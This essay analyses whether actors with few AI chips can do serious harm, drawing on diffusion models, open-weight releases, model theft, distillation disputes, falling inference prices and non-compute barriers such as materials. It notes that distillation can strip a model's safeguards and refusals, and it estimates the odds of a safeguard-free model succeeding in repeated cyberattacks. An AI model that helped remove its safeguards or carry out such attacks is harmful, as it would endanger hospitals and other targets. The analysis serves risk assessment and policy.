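The conclusion that an actor with few chips can do little harm with AI doesn't need all four premises. The first two together would keep dangerous models away from poorly equipped actors, and either of the others could limit the harm if such an actor got one. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to find a serious kind of harm that none of these barriers prevents.

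### Large training runs and new abilities

The best support for linking danger to large training runs comes from a simple economic model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). It starts from the fact that training an AI model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The price fell because chips did more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms needed less arithmetic for the same result.

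In a longer version from 2023, Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money an actor spends on training, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the actors with the largest budgets reach levels nobody has reached before.

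Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend a good deal without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, can spend very little. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. The large investors reach that level first, followed by the secondary actors and then the compute-limited actors. By the time the last group reaches it, the large investors have better models.

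The example has no dates, but we can estimate some. AI chips have doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of ability about every eight months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level by about three quarters each year. Suppose training a model with Capability X costs $100 million at first.

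| Actor | Training budget | Wait for Capability X | How far $100 million goes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | None | As far as at the start |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | 3.3 years | 100 times as far |
| Compute-limited actor | $10,000 | 6.6 years | 10,000 times as far |

The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. Both assumptions make small actors look stronger than they are relative to the leading companies, which keep many of their methods secret and spend more every year. Anthropic's spending on compute, for instance, has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

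However, some worrying abilities don't require a large training run. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, that is about 80 H100-hours, which would cost less than $300 at the median advertised hourly price. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools of this kind could help with weapons development. The software that guides an attack drone to its target is also small.

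A defender of the premise can fairly reply that the final training run was the smallest part of the work behind AlphaFold. DeepMind also needed experts, many failed experiments and a collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. These requirements limit who can build such a system, but less so once the method is public. Academics have since rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it themselves.

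Progress at the frontier could also make small training runs more dangerous. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which leading models automate AI research and find more efficient algorithms. Algorithms found this way at the companies with the most chips would then reduce the number of chips everyone else needs.

The premise that little computing power means little danger is roughly true of general-purpose models when a new ability first appears, but it becomes less true of them every year. It is false for some specialised tools.

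### Getting a model without training one

The model of Pilz and colleagues has a third assumption, that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. This overstates the advantage of large investors, because most individuals would download a model rather than save for six years to train one. Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption later in the paper.

The easiest way for actors with little computing power to get a capable model is to download one with openly released weights. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers cannot undo an open release.

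Developers could stop releasing their models openly. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can keep the model to itself, and American chip rules may slow the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. However, Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. A ban on these models would cost those developers money and would not remove the copies that people already have.

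Stealing a model is much harder, but a small group could benefit from someone else's theft if the thief published the model or sold copies. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company had started sharing it with approved researchers. Companies guard their leading models far better now, and a small group would probably need an insider to steal one.

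Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying the model. Developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them.

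This kind of training is cheap. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on the set three times, the job would take about 56 H100-hours at Meta's efficiency and cost around $200 at the median advertised price. Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part, which was training Qwen itself.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American complaints about distillation grew during 2026. In February, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) in a joint advisory. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's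 knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and believe it makes development much faster and cheaper.

China had already rejected similar complaints. Its embassy called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the two governments disagree mainly about how the companies got the answers and what they were allowed to do with them.

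They also disagree about how much distillation helped. The same American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' figures fit either view. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 1% of the total. Distillation therefore can't have replaced ordinary training. But a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model much more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so distillation's contribution could be far larger than its share of the tokens.

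Distillation helps most when a company already has many chips, because it requires a good student model to start with. It also keeps companies dependent on those ahead of them, as the Shanghai researchers warned. For a small group, it matters more that several of the accused companies publish their models, because an ability that a Chinese company copies from a closed American model can then end up in a free download.

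The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model truthful and ideologically neutral. Distillation could also remove safeguards against misuse, because developers who want a capable copy have little reason to collect the original's refusals.

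The claim that small actors cannot get dangerous models therefore holds for the newest closed models, but only for a time.

### Harms that need volume and harms that need one success

An actor with a dangerous model still has to run it. Pilz and colleagues point out that computing power determines how many copies of a model an actor can run, so control over large clusters would let governments limit large-scale misuse. This argument is weaker for harms that a few copies could cause.

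Mass surveillance does require a lot of computing power. If a government wanted a model to read everything that 10 million people say, at 10,000 words a day each, the model would have to process about 133 billion tokens a day. At the earlier estimate of 2,500 tokens a second per H100, this would take around 600 chips running constantly and cost roughly $19 million a year. A small state could afford this, but hardly any individual or criminal group could, and they would not have the recordings either.

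Fraud and propaganda also require many messages, but generating text takes so little computing power that a lack of it rarely limits them. The home server described earlier could generate 7,500 messages of 300 tokens each for about 35 cents' worth of electricity. Fraudsters have more trouble getting the messages past spam filters and collecting the money without getting caught.

Other harms need only one success, such as a break-in that shuts down a hospital or the theft of a valuable secret. Suppose a group had a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and spent $100,000 on almost 600 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding against a real organisation, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 45%.

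An attacker with more computing power has an advantage against the hardest targets, because larger token budgets help models finish harder tasks. A poorly equipped group will mostly have to settle for badly defended organisations, but these may include hospitals, so it can still do serious harm.

### When an early lead protects defenders

The performance effect may help defenders, because the companies with the most computing power will usually have the best models. Pilz and colleagues suggest using those models to detect attacks and disinformation. Even if an attacker had an equally good model, the defenders could run more copies of theirs, and run them faster.

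A lead only helps if defenders have time to use it. Suppose a company's new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and an open model can do the same six months later. Defenders have those six months to find the flaws, write the fixes and install them everywhere. A cloud company that runs its own software may need only days. A hospital with old scanners may need years, and the manufacturer may no longer exist, so the hospital could still be exposed when the open model comes out.

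The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Pilz and colleagues note that developers can miss a dangerous ability in testing, so it is discovered only after the model is widely available. They want developers to share their findings with governments early to allow more time for repairs. Even then, companies may have little incentive to build defences for other people, and some defences need legal permission. For instance, protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.

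In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent developed with a protein model. The defender might not easily find a cure, even with a very capable model that is somewhat better than the attacker's. A defender who finds one still has to test, manufacture and distribute it while people are already ill.

The lead also matters less once attackers' models are good enough. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds almost nothing. Similarly, if a fraudulent email already convinces its reader, a better model wouldn't improve the result. The leading companies would still have more chips, but little advantage in quality.

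If the most advanced models turn out to be hard to control, a careful company might refuse to use its best model even for defence, while falling costs would gradually let less careful developers build a similar one.

Defenders are therefore most likely to stay ahead where one organisation controls the system and can repair it quickly, and least likely to in biology or wherever old equipment is hard to replace.

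### What falling prices do in a few years

The cost barriers weaken over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

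This is the cost of using models, which falls faster than the cost of training them. If it applied to a task that now costs $10 million, the price would have to fall 10,000-fold to reach $1,000:

ln(10,000) ÷ ln(13) = 9.21 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 3.6 years

By the middle of 2030, a teenager with a summer job would then be able to afford a task that only a large company or a state could afford in late 2026. This result depends heavily on the estimate used.

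| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall | Time from $10 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score, on average | 13-fold | 3.6 years |
| The same, two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 6 years |
| Price of a given level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5.7 years |
| Advertised price per token at constant quality | 1.7-fold | 18 years |

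The first two rows come from Roodman and Bye, who find that the price falls fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score. If the pace slowed steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year and then held, the whole fall would take a little over four years. The range in the third row comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025).

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which tracked advertised prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for the models' abilities. Prices per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last six months.

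The estimates differ so much partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Someone planning a crime on a small budget would look for the cheapest model that works, so the faster estimates are probably more relevant here.

A benchmark is still a poor stand-in for a real operation. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, where the model gets a well-defined problem. A real intruder has to deal with missing information and failed attempts, and somebody may have to check the results. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task after adjusting for quality, although the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure.

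Some models may also have seen the test questions during training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. A cheap model that has partly memorised a test will seem more capable for its price than it is.

Unlike benchmarks, targets also change over time. The science questions in a 2025 benchmark will be no harder in 2030, but a bank's network should be harder to break into, because its defenders can buy cheaper AI too.

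Finally, AI is only part of the cost of most operations. Suppose a $10 million operation spends $6 million on AI and $4 million on staff, equipment and access. If the price of AI falls 10,000-fold, the AI costs $600, but the operation still costs just over $4 million. Cheaper AI helps a small group a great deal only if it also replaces most of the other things the group would have to pay for.

### Skill, access, materials and organisation

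The strongest argument for not worrying much about actors with few chips is that most of them also lack other things they would need to do great harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried repeatedly to attack people with biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have killed. More computing power would have done little to solve the cult's problems with production and delivery.

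AI most directly eases a shortage of skill, since a good model can supply expertise that a group would otherwise have to recruit. In Anthropic's trial, access to a model more than doubled the scores that experts gave participants' weapon plans. In cybersecurity, models can do much of the skilled work themselves. But a model cannot give a group hands-on laboratory skill, and people who have never done the work may not notice when its advice is wrong.

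Materials are harder to replace. A drone needs a motor and explosives, and a biological weapon needs equipment and biological material. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who already has all the necessary knowledge. These controls work equally well however much computing power the attacker has. They do nothing against an attack carried out entirely on computers, for which the materials are a laptop and an internet connection.

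Organisation can also make up for a lack of chips. North Korea has no known AI cluster of any size, yet the FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The hackers had years of practice, state protection and a money-laundering network, none of which a small criminal group gets by downloading a good model.
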